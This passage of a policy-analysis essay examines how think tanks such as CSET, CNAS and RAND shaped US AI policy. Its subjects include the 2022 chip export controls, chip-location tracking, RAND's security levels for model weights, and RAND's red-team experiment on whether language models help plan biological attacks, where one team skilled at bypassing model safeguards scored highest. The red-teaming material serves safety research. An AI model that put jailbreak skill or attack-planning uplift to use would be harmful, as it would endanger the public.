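More documents are available from Congress and the think tanks around it. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), Furnas, LaPira and Wang matched 49,345 congressional committee reports and hearing documents, and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear leaning to the left or right, to a database of 122 million scientific publications. Furnas and LaPira had also worked on the experiment in which congressional staff favored information from think tanks that shared their ideology.

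Both parties cite more science than they used to. Fewer than a fifth of the documents cited any in 1995, compared with more than 35 percent in 2020. Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it added an average of 196 scientific citations over the next two-year Congress. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from right-leaning ones.

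The parties also cite different papers. Only 5 to 6 percent of the cited papers appeared in documents from both sides. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because a paper cited only once can't have been cited by both. To estimate the overlap if party made no difference, the researchers randomly reshuffled the citations, keeping the totals for each party and each paper the same, and found an overlap of 12 to 13 percent. Among papers cited at least twice, the overlap was 31 percent in Congress and 21 percent for think tanks, compared with an expected 59 and 51 percent.

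The parties may work on different problems, so Furnas and colleagues also compared documents with nearly identical titles. The gap remained. The left-of-center Urban Institute and the right-of-center Employment Policies Institute each wrote about the minimum wage. Together they cited 62 papers, but only one appeared in both documents. The Urban Institute cited work on who gains from a higher minimum wage, while the Employment Policies Institute cited almost nothing but work on lost jobs. Both documents could be accurate, and a legislator who read only one would still see only one side of the question.

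This result suggests why an official might want a broker that reads both literatures, but the researchers did not test whether such brokers exist. They left out centrist and nonpartisan think tanks, probably including RAND and possibly CSET and CNAS. Their documents end in 2021, before AI risk was a major subject in Congress, and they do not report separately on AI risk. The acknowledgments list support from Data for Progress and Tides Advocacy, both on the American left. A Republican reader might hold that against the study, although its data and code are public.

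Preprints also make up a much smaller share of the science cited in Congress than in AI dockets. They were under 2 percent of the papers that only one party's committees cited, 1.7 percent of those that only left-leaning think tanks cited, and 3.4 percent of those that only right-leaning think tanks cited. The share in AI dockets was 42 percent. The two studies define a preprint somewhat differently, but that can't explain so large a gap. A committee aide who usually handles evidence on health or wages is used to peer-reviewed work, and may not realize how much of the work on AI has not been reviewed.

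The researchers also surveyed about 3,500 people who work in and around policy, including congressional staff, civil servants, lobbyists and judges. Among them, 96 percent of Democrats trusted scientists at least partly to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64 percent of Republicans. Similarly, 61 percent of Democrats and 23 percent of Republicans called the National Academies very trustworthy. A broker that depends on scientific credentials may therefore start out more trusted by Democrats than by Republicans.

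### Who testifies about AI

Witness lists show who got to speak to a committee. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on "Oversight of AI" that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach concludes that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, counting ten of sixteen. But the list at the end of the paper has 21 witnesses, and Leach files eight of them under the technology industry alone. Thirteen have a past or present industry label, including the professors Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio.

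Industry was the largest group on either count, but its witnesses did not all have the same interests. Three of its eight witnesses ran small companies and appeared at the hearing on election deepfakes, and their interests are unlikely to match those of OpenAI or Microsoft. Only one witness, Helen Toner of CSET, came from an organization usually called a think tank. Leach files her under academia and, formerly, the technology industry. Toner appeared at the last hearing, "Insiders' Perspectives", and the subcommittee may have invited her more because she had sat on OpenAI's board than for her policy analysis.

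Leach also read the transcripts for ideas that senators shared with industry witnesses, and found three: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that developing it serves American values against China's. In the first hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. In the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses without that qualification. He may plausibly have absorbed the claim from Altman.

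Another of Leach's examples is weaker. An NVIDIA executive and Senator Cory Booker both described AI as a genie out of the bottle in the subcommittee's hearings. But Booker said it in the first hearing and the executive in the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from that testimony. The phrase is also a cliché, so two people using it is poor evidence that one influenced the other.

Think tanks do get invited to other hearings. In 2025, a fellow at the R Street Institute testified at three House hearings on AI within three months, covering competition with China, federal and state regulation, and the government's own use of AI. Ban, Park and You compiled records of 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses between 1960 and 2018 for *How Are Politicians Informed?*. Furnas and colleagues found no sign in witness data that Republicans make up for fewer scientific citations by calling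 more witnesses from outside universities and research. These records stop before most of the hearings on AI, so for now the evidence on who speaks to Congress about AI consists mainly of small sets like Leach's.

### What a citation can prove

A footnote in a comment proves that the commenter supplied a source, but not that anyone at the agency opened it, understood it or changed a decision because of it. Tran and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Many of the dockets they studied were requests for information that have not yet led to a rule, so there was no outcome to compare with the comments.

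Citations in the other direction, from an agency to a comment, show that somebody at the agency noticed the comment, but not that it persuaded them. Agencies have a legal reason to mention comments whether or not they find them persuasive, because a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored them. Tran and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies building a record that would stand up in court while keeping their own policy.

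*When Will They Listen?*, an older Mercatus Center study, fits this explanation. It found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised about economically important rules. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, but requests to change the policy succeeded much less often. Agencies wrote their most detailed replies to comments about a rule's legal basis, yet rarely changed policy because of them. A long reply may therefore mean that the agency's lawyers were worried rather than that the commenter had made progress.

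This makes it risky to use citations as a measure of influence. In *Why Comment?*, Kinnard (2026) counted how often the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, cited letters from members of Congress in its final rules between 2010 and 2022. The SEC responded more to better letters than to letters from powerful members, which is encouraging for anyone who supplies evidence. But if the SEC behaves like the agencies in Love's study, Kinnard may have measured which letters the SEC chose to acknowledge rather than which ones influenced it.

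Comparing the text of a rule before and after the comments comes closer to measuring influence. *DOCKET* (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 pairs of a comment and a provision it addressed. In 13.8 percent of the pairs, the final rule used specific wording from the comment that was not in the draft. In another 15.8 percent, the agency met the commenter's concern in its own words. The agency rejected the suggestion in 35.4 percent, and in the remaining 35.0 percent the comment and the provision only shared a topic. Influence of either kind was more common where the agency had added a provision after the draft (58 percent of pairs) than where it had only amended existing text (about 23 percent). Even matching wording doesn't prove that a particular comment had influence, since several commenters may have used the same phrase, or the agency may have taken it from a statute.

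*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) compares Environmental Protection Agency rules one obligation at a time. Fan and Yao argue that checking whether a rule's introduction mentions a commenter is too crude, because a single rule can contain hundreds of obligations and the commenter may care about only one. According to Tran and colleagues, studies of this kind find at best a weak association between what commenters ask for and what final rules contain. Commenters are especially unlikely to get an agency to change a "must" to a "may." An analysis on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog found that fewer than one percent of the obligations that survived from draft to final rule changed this way. Agencies were more likely to drop or replace an obligation than to soften it.

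Citation counts can also miss real influence. An office that borrows a definition from a think tank's report may not credit it. Congressional staff mostly use science strategically, so a committee document may cite a think tank's report because it agrees with a decision already made, while the conversation that led to the decision appears nowhere. An analyst on secondment who helps draft a rule on AI would leave no citation, and could easily have more effect on the rule than the organizations that sent in the longest lists of their own work.

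## Case history: CSET, CNAS and controls on AI chips

*The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), a legal summary of the October 2022 controls on AI chips, describes them as an interim final rule. An agency can put such a rule into force before taking comments, so there is no docket of earlier comments to search for think tanks' influence. If think tanks influenced the rule, they did so through reports that officials had already read, or through people who had become officials.

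Political scientists study cases like this by process tracing. They break a causal explanation into steps, work out what dated documents and testimony each step should have produced, and look for them. They then do the same for rival explanations. The explanation to test here is that CSET researchers found a weak point in China's chip supply, turned it into policy options, joined the White House and helped write a rule.

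### The finding

Advanced AI needs specialized chips. In December 2019, the CSET researcher Saif Khan explained why in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, a brief with about five pages of text. According to Khan (2019), training a leading system of the time could cost tens of millions of dollars on AI chips, and orders of magnitude more on older, general-purpose chips.

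No country could make these chips alone. Six companies had 78 percent of the market for the machines used in chip factories, called fabs, and three countries had more than 90 percent. Photolithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon, had the fewest suppliers. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, which the newest chips required and which cost more than $100 million each. Only ASML and Nikon of Japan supplied the next most advanced type, argon fluoride immersion machines.

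Engineers grade chips by "node", a figure in nanometers (nm), and a smaller node generally means a faster and more efficient chip. Leading AI chips were at 16 nm or below. China's best fab had reached 14 nm, but with imported machines. Khan estimated that without those machines Chinese fabs would eventually be limited to 90 nm or worse, and that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade.

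Export controls already listed the relevant machines, but licensing officers often approved the sales. Khan suggested that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan refuse most licenses. He also warned that equipment makers would lose sales, that some might move to countries without controls, and that China could retaliate.

### From finding to options

Another CSET brief assessed where export controls on AI technology would be "effective, ineffective or even damaging". *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, January 2021) mapped the industry and identified where America and its allies had the most leverage. A companion brief, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), used that analysis to set out options for officials.

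Khan ranked three goals. The first was to slow China's construction of advanced fabs, and the second, if that failed, was to slow its chip design. If either worked, China would still need foreign chips, and the third goal was for the United States and its allies to control who got them. Khan then gave eight options for meeting these goals, a decision tree and a table of possible cutoffs. A 45 nm cutoff would put about $9.6 billion of equipment sales at risk in 2021, and a 16 nm cutoff only $1.1 billion. An official without technical expertise could use the table to weigh a stricter rule against its cost to industry.

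The rule Commerce issued on October 7, 2022 resembled the brief in some respects and contradicted it in others. *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (Sheehan, 2022) described a requirement for a hard-to-get license to sell advanced chips to anyone in China, along with wider limits on chipmaking equipment. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) described a further provision restricting what American citizens and green card holders could do.

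| | Khan's brief, January 2021 | Rule of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment for advanced fabs | Refuse licenses below a cutoff, such as 16 nm | License needed for fabs making logic chips at 16/14 nm or below |
| Advanced chips | Allow most civilian sales, block military and surveillance uses | License needed for any buyer in China |
| Chips made abroad with American tools | One of the options | Included |
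| Allies | Act together | United States acted first, alone |
| Remote access through cloud services | One of the options | Not included |
| Americans helping Chinese chipmakers | Not among the options | Restricted |

The cutoff is weak evidence of the brief's influence, because chips at about 16 nm and below use a different transistor structure and any competent engineer might draw the line there. The difference in the second row matters more. Khan had advised the United States and its allies to "broadly permit" chip exports for peaceful commercial uses. The White House took one of the available legal tools, control over chips made abroad with American technology, and used it much more widely than the brief recommended.

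### From CSET to the White House

Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, called for allied controls on chipmaking equipment in testimony to the House Budget Committee in September 2020. Chivvis (2026), in a history of Joe Biden's China policy for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, draws on interviews with former officials to describe how CSET staff joined the administration. By March 2021 Matheny held a joint post at the National Security Council (NSC) and the White House science office. Tarun Chhabra, also from CSET, became the NSC's senior director for technology. Khan testified to the Senate in March 2021 and joined the NSC staff in April.

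Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, joined the government on secondment. Records obtained by the *Washington Examiner* show that Matheny hired him under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, according to *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it monthly. Critics call this a conflict of interest because one philanthropy supplied almost all of CSET's funding. Buchanan says he followed the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

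The NSC technology team had settled its approach by the summer of 2021, in an internal strategy paper that a committee of cabinet-level officials approved. A first plan for the controls was ready late that year, and the agencies then argued over it. According to Chivvis, the Treasury was the most vocal opponent. Its officials expected China to catch up anyway, and thought the United States would have more leverage if Chinese companies still depended on American technology. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had some sympathy with this view, but Biden sided with the NSC.

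Buchanan tells a similar story in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025. He says a small group arrived in 2021 believing that computing power would decide who led in AI, and that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, "gave us a lot of rope". He recalls a colleague saying in a meeting that Professor Buchanan had worked out the theory but the people in the room were dealing with practice. Buchanan considers the theory the easy part, since several of the group had published it in 2019 and 2020.

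The dates of the reports, the job moves, the terms of the secondment and the text of the rule are on record. Testimony, much of it anonymous, supports the claim that the CSET alumni pushed for controls and won an argument inside government. It is only an inference that CSET's reports, as distinct from its former staff, shaped the rule, or that the rule would have been different without them.

### Rival explanations

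Officials wanted to keep technology from China before CSET had published anything on chips. In November 2018, according to War on the Rocks, the Commerce Department proposed 14 categories of emerging technology for export control, one of which covered all of AI. In 2019, the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's license to ship its best machines to China. Khan identified those machines as a chokepoint the same year. In October 2020, Platzer and Sargent (2020) told Congress in *Semiconductors* that many policymakers saw strength in chips as vital to national security. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, dates key parts of the strategy to the first Trump administration.

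Staff inside government also did much of the analysis. Chris McGuire, who had come to the NSC from the State Department, led the search for chokepoints and legal tools with Chhabra and the NSC's economics team. The Pentagon was worried about the Chinese military's progress. McGuire had earlier been research director of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up. The commission reached similar conclusions to CSET's about chips, but its influence is hard to separate from CSET's because Matheny was one of its members.

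China's reaction to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 explains some of the timing. One official told Chivvis that the reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger".

The hiring may also have been a result of the policy. Sullivan may have wanted a harder line on Chinese technology and chosen advisers who already agreed. In that case, CSET was a convenient place to recruit, and without it the administration might have found similar people elsewhere.

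### What would settle it

Process tracing relies partly on evidence that must exist if an explanation is true. If Khan's reports influenced the NSC's strategy paper, they had to come out before it, and they did. A later date would have ruled out that explanation. Passing the test shows only that it is possible, because every rival explanation passes its own version of the test.

The second kind of evidence would be hard to explain unless the story were true. An example would be a 2021 draft of the rule that repeated an unusual phrase or a table error from Khan's brief. No such document is public.

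To show that the rule would have differed without the brokers, researchers would need at least three kinds of evidence. The first is the 2021 strategy paper and the successive drafts, with a record of who changed what. The second is the files of Commerce and Pentagon staff from 2020, to see what those offices would have proposed on their own. The third is testimony from people who lost the argument, such as Treasury officials, who have no reason to flatter CSET. Buchanan is proud of the controls, and Chhabra now runs national security policy at Anthropic, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. Anthropic has lobbied to keep the controls.

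The existing accounts also disagree in places. Chivvis writes that industry lobbying slowed the decision, and quotes an official who called the efforts of firms such as Nvidia a "scorched-earth campaign". But according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), the 2022 rule caught Nvidia off guard. Perhaps most of the lobbying came later, or Nvidia knew that controls were coming but not how strict they would be. Dated records of meetings would show which explanation is right.

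Some controls on chips for China would probably have come without CSET and CNAS, given the momentum from the Trump years. It is much less certain that they would have come as early as October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. The think tanks' strongest claim to influence is over the breadth of the ban on chips. So broad a ban made sense only to people who expected AI to keep improving as developers added computing power, and few officials believed that in 2021. Yet CSET's own chip specialist had advised against such a ban in print. The group may therefore have brought this belief about computing power into government more than a set of recommendations.

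### CNAS and chip smuggling

A ban on chips creates a market for smuggled ones. In 2023, CNAS analysts proposed measures against smuggling, including a chip registry. In January 2024, CNAS published a proposal to build security functions into the chips themselves.

Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, which sets a minimum, and researchers at CNAS and at Epoch AI, a research institute, have built statistical models to estimate the rest. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with the CSET analyst Jacob Feldgoise, reports one estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That would be enough for one or two leading AI supercomputers. The models rely on a guess about what share of smuggling the authorities detect, and the total depends heavily on whether that share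 is half or a tenth.

Location checks are meant to raise that share. In the ping-based version, a trusted server sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometers away. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be busy. Feldgoise and two colleagues compared pings with site visits, GPS, video inspections and other methods. Only pings and physical inspections met their standards for security and accuracy. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

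The idea has reached Congress as the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a critique by a self-described layperson, quotes the bill's main requirement that, within a year of enactment, exported chips must have some mechanism for detecting diversion. The Commerce Department would choose from several kinds of mechanism, including pings.

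The Semiconductor Industry Association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not put this in writing and did not comment. In November 2026, negotiators were considering the bill and two others on chip security for the annual defense bill, with a final text due in December.

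The evidence that CNAS influenced the bill is weaker than the evidence that CSET influenced the 2022 rule. CNAS's fullest study of smuggling came out in June 2025, a month after the bill, so only its earlier work could have prompted the bill. No public testimony connects CNAS to the bill. Rehman suspects that industry pressure made the deadlines longer in the committee's version than in the first, so lobbyists may have influenced the bill as much as think tanks did.

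### Chip rules since 2022

The October 2022 controls, which concern China, are separate from the diffusion rule of January 2025, though news stories sometimes confuse the two. The Biden administration tightened the China controls in October 2023, when it began counting a chip's performance density as well as its total performance, and again in 2024. The diffusion rule covered the whole world, sorting countries into three groups and capping the number of advanced chips that most of them could buy. In conversation with Chivvis, a former official described the thinking behind such limits as "a nonproliferation regime for supercomputers".

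The Trump administration rescinded the diffusion rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it, but the China controls remained in place. The *Washington Examiner* article, after describing Buchanan's work on exports to China, says that the administration rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports", which fits the diffusion rule.

The United States has since both loosened and tightened its controls on AI chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Before that, it had presumed denial since 2022, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). On May 31 the bureau confirmed that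 foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licenses. Officials disputed whether the rules had ever had a gap there, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

The latest change is another interim final rule, from November 16, 2026, which took effect on November 19. It restricts chip sales to overseas data centers that could give indirect access to companies from countries under American arms embargoes, including China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also requires licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the commerce secretary sees a high risk of diversion, and gives companies with pending sales 90 days to get them.

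Chinese companies had been renting computing power abroad that they could not buy. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, says the rule closes that gap. Khan had listed control of cloud access as option 8 almost six years earlier, in January 2021. But the rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned in a scandal that touched on Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company suspected of selling such access to Chinese customers. As with the Pelosi visit, an outside event, rather than the brief, seems to have determined the timing.

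### Whether the controls worked

Supporters of the controls point to the gap between American and Chinese chips. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote in 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from its Chinese rival Huawei, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's newest chip trailed one that Nvidia released in 2022. CSIS reports that two senior executives at Chinese AI companies have said a lack of advanced chips is holding them back. Their statements are good evidence because they had no obvious reason to help the case for American controls.

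Nvidia was well ahead before 2022, so some of the gap would exist even without the controls. Feith attributes a significant part of the gap to the controls, but nobody can observe how China would have done without them.

The best-known evidence on the other side is DeepSeek, whose R1 model startled investors in January 2025. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, the company trained it on Nvidia H800 chips, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023. So R1 mostly shows that the first rule set its threshold in the wrong place. Buchanan says that with hindsight he would have used the 2023 measure from the start and restricted high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, earlier. Involving specialists did not prevent a serious technical mistake, though it may have helped the government notice and correct it within a year.

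The controls seem to have leaked most in chipmaking equipment, the chokepoint that Khan identified in 2019. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Buchanan, cites a chart in which exports of this equipment doubled after the rule. Washington had negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments instead of claiming legal authority over their companies' sales, and it restricted some Chinese fabs while nearby fabs kept buying.

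Many experts thought the advice was wrong. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank behind the Center for Data Innovation, accepted that advanced chips should not reach China's military. But ITIF (2025) argued that blocking the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, went too far. The block had cost Nvidia $5.5 billion, and in ITIF's view it would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. Khan had also warned that broad unilateral controls might send the American chip industry into decline. Nvidia has not declined, and was worth $4 trillion by August 2025 because demand elsewhere more than made up for lost Chinese sales.

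CNAS (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same demand, arguing that fabs cannot keep up with orders, so every chip sold to China leaves one fewer for American companies and allies. A seller with a waiting list can't rebut this argument, though one with spare stock could easily have done so two years after the first rule.

Some of the favorable assessments came from people close to the policy. In *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, published two months after the 2022 rule, Rasser and Wolf (2022) judged that the administration had got the rule's scope, scale and timing right. CNAS also published the article, and Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at Commerce, was by then a fellow at CSET. Their arguments may be sound, but they are not independent confirmation of CSET's advice.

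The Treasury's objection is the hardest to test. Its officials predicted that China, once cut off, would build its own chip industry and end up nearly as capable and less dependent. Biden's team replied that Xi Jinping was already trying to do that, so continued sales would only help the Chinese military in the meantime. If the team was right, the controls have gained the United States some years and done it little harm. The harm the Treasury predicted would appear only when Chinese fabs can do without ASML, and Khan's ten-year forecast for that runs until the end of 2029.

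## Case history: RAND on model security, biological risk and the 2023 executive order

By the spring of 2023, Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had left the White House and was running RAND. Jeff Alstott, another former White House official, worked there as a senior information scientist. As with the chip controls, it is hard to separate what RAND published from what its well-connected staff did in private. But more of RAND's work is on the record, including congressional testimony with exact numbers and an experiment whose result weakened a claim a RAND witness had made to the Senate.

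### Grading the security of model weights

RAND (2024) offered a scale for judging which attackers an AI company can keep away from its model weights. Asking this is more useful to an official than asking whether the company protects its weights, because the company will say that it does.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it, which RAND puts at a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running the stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words, and the thief could ignore the developer's restrictions. Weights are also easier to guard than a model's design, because an engineer can memorize a design but the weights of a leading model fill terabytes.

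The RAND team interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies and four others used to. The rest were government security staff, people from the security industry and two specialists in insider threats.

The team sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. Amateurs are at the bottom. Above them are professional hackers looking for easy targets, then criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, then leading state hacking groups on routine operations. The top class is the most capable states when they prioritize a theft.

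The team then listed 38 ways to get at the weights, from password guessing to bribery and armed break-ins. It included an attack if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the attack likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. The experts then scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and debated the scores in workshops.

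The team used these scores to set five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to defeat the matching class of attacker. A defense first appears at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it prevents, meaning they could plausibly carry it out. For example, eight attacks scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for at least one of the state classes, so defenses against them first appear at SL4 or SL5.

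At SL1, a company mostly needs to use ordinary commercial security products properly. At SL3, it cuts the number of people who can access the weights and requires them to work through software that is hard to copy from. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need nearly four months to copy one terabyte.

A senator and a security engineer can both use the term "SL3", which makes the scale a good example of what Guston called a boundary object. But its scores are a rough average of expert opinions, and the experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about states, the attackers that worry national security officials most. Nobody has tested whether a company that adopts every SL4 measure can keep a state out. The field is also small enough that one of the two peer reviewers worked at CNAS and the other at RAND itself.

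In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels to describe how much security it recommends for models that reach various danger thresholds. The company says it borrows the principles behind the levels, not the specific measures. RAND had invited companies to adapt its lists of measures, which it called neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. This flexibility probably made the levels easier to adopt, but it also means that two companies can cite the same level and have quite different defenses.

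### An experiment on planning biological attacks

In September 2023, Alstott told a Senate subcommittee that existing AI models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks" that would cause pandemics (*Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, 2023). In January 2024, RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), which tested a similar claim.

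Attackers can also find useful information without AI, so the researchers compared AI with the sources already available. They set up 12 teams of three researchers, with a mix of strategic, biological and AI experience, to play attackers in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each had the internet and a different language model. The researchers did not name the models, which both dated from the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan, and did no laboratory work.

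Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). To keep any one expert from dominating, the expert with the lowest score explained it first, the one with the highest score replied, and everyone then scored again. Because an attack needs both its biological and security parts to work, the researchers combined the two scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan that scored 9 on one and 1 on the other would get 3 overall, compared with 5 under an ordinary average.

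Plans from teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and plans from teams with a model averaged 3.30. If models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64 percent of the time (p = 0.64). Teams using one model did slightly better than the internet-only teams and teams using the other did slightly worse, but neither difference was statistically significant. None of the plans came near the "satisfactory" range, which began at 7. Teams using the first model complained that it refused many questions, and some using the second said that checking its answers slowed them down.

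Three extra teams tried one of the scenarios with a model. Two of them knew little about biology or AI, and their plans ranked last and third from last among all 15. The third team was skilled at getting past models' safeguards and scored highest, at 5.24, though the researchers attributed this to its members' reading rather than the model. Its score isn't quite comparable with the others, because only four experts scored the plan and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Even so, the choice of people seems to have mattered more than access to a model.

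With four teams on one side and eight on the other, the experiment could have missed a real effect. A rough calculation from the published scores gives a 95 percent range from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. A gain of 0.8 would have been sizable, since the internet teams averaged only 3.52. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured how far models were from being useful to an attacker, and advised officials to keep watching. RAND's reviewers also missed an error in the report, which gives biological weapons' share of recorded terrorist attacks as 0.0001 percent. The correct figure is about 0.017 percent, or 36 of 209,706 attacks.

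The result was awkward for advocates of caution, because biological attack was one of the clearest dangers they could describe to officials. It was also awkward for RAND. Alstott's statement is consistent with the result, because a model may assist someone without doing better than a search engine, but a senator who heard the testimony would hardly have drawn that distinction. RAND published the result anyway, which is some evidence of its independence, but not strong evidence, because the study was small and left open the possibility that later models would be dangerous.

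Later evidence is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices did laboratory work, the stage RAND had left out. Help from models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

Companies have nonetheless become more cautious about their newest models. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treated the model as having reached the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological risk, which covers existing weapons. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

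The trial's result and the company's judgments can both be right. Hong's team measured how novices did on average with models from mid-2025, while a company deciding on safeguards has to consider a newer model and the most capable person who might misuse it. RAND's result is now evidence about models more than three years old, so an official who cites it in a debate about current models is misusing it.

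### What policy games record

RAND's games on AGI have no comparison group. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes games in which players face a crisis that is also a sign that AI is about to transform the world. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, and sometimes the players act as a cabinet-level committee that must recommend a response to the president. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one such scenario.

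Girven, who works on the series at RAND, counted 52 games across nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. The two-hour games therefore averaged about 13 players, who include policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders.

After a set of games, RAND staff write up the issues the players raised, the capabilities they thought the government lacked and "playbooks" for using those capabilities. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists better biological surveillance and closer monitoring of how AI spreads for a scenario about AI and disease. In November 2026, Sytsma and three colleagues published a write-up of 26 games that covers two scenarios, one on an economic crisis and one on business and civil society.

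The repetition can mislead readers, because 26 games are no better evidence than one that a scenario will happen. Similarly, 26 mock juries hearing the same invented murder case would show how jurors reason, not how often people commit murder. People who accept an invitation to a game about AGI probably also take AGI more seriously than colleagues who decline. RAND also writes both the scenario and the summary.

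Players sometimes bring real knowledge. A labor official might remark that a state's unemployment office could not process four times its usual claims. That remark would be evidence about the office, and somebody could check it.

In its abstract for the 26 games, RAND is careful to describe what participants believed. But in the headline summary above the findings, it writes that disruption from AGI "could outpace every tool the government currently has to respond", without mentioning the participants. An official who reads only that sentence is likely to take it for RAND's own forecast.

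### Who wrote the reporting rules

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI, on October 30, 2023. *By the Numbers*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts 150 requirements in it. RAND contributed mainly to section 4, on safety and security, and especially to a few paragraphs about the largest AI models.

Under the executive order (Federal Register, 2023), companies had to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or arithmetic steps. They also had to report who held the weights, how they protected them, and what their safety tests had shown about dangers such as biological weapons. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters. The smallest cluster that had to be reported would need almost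 12 days at its theoretical top speed to perform 10²⁶ operations.

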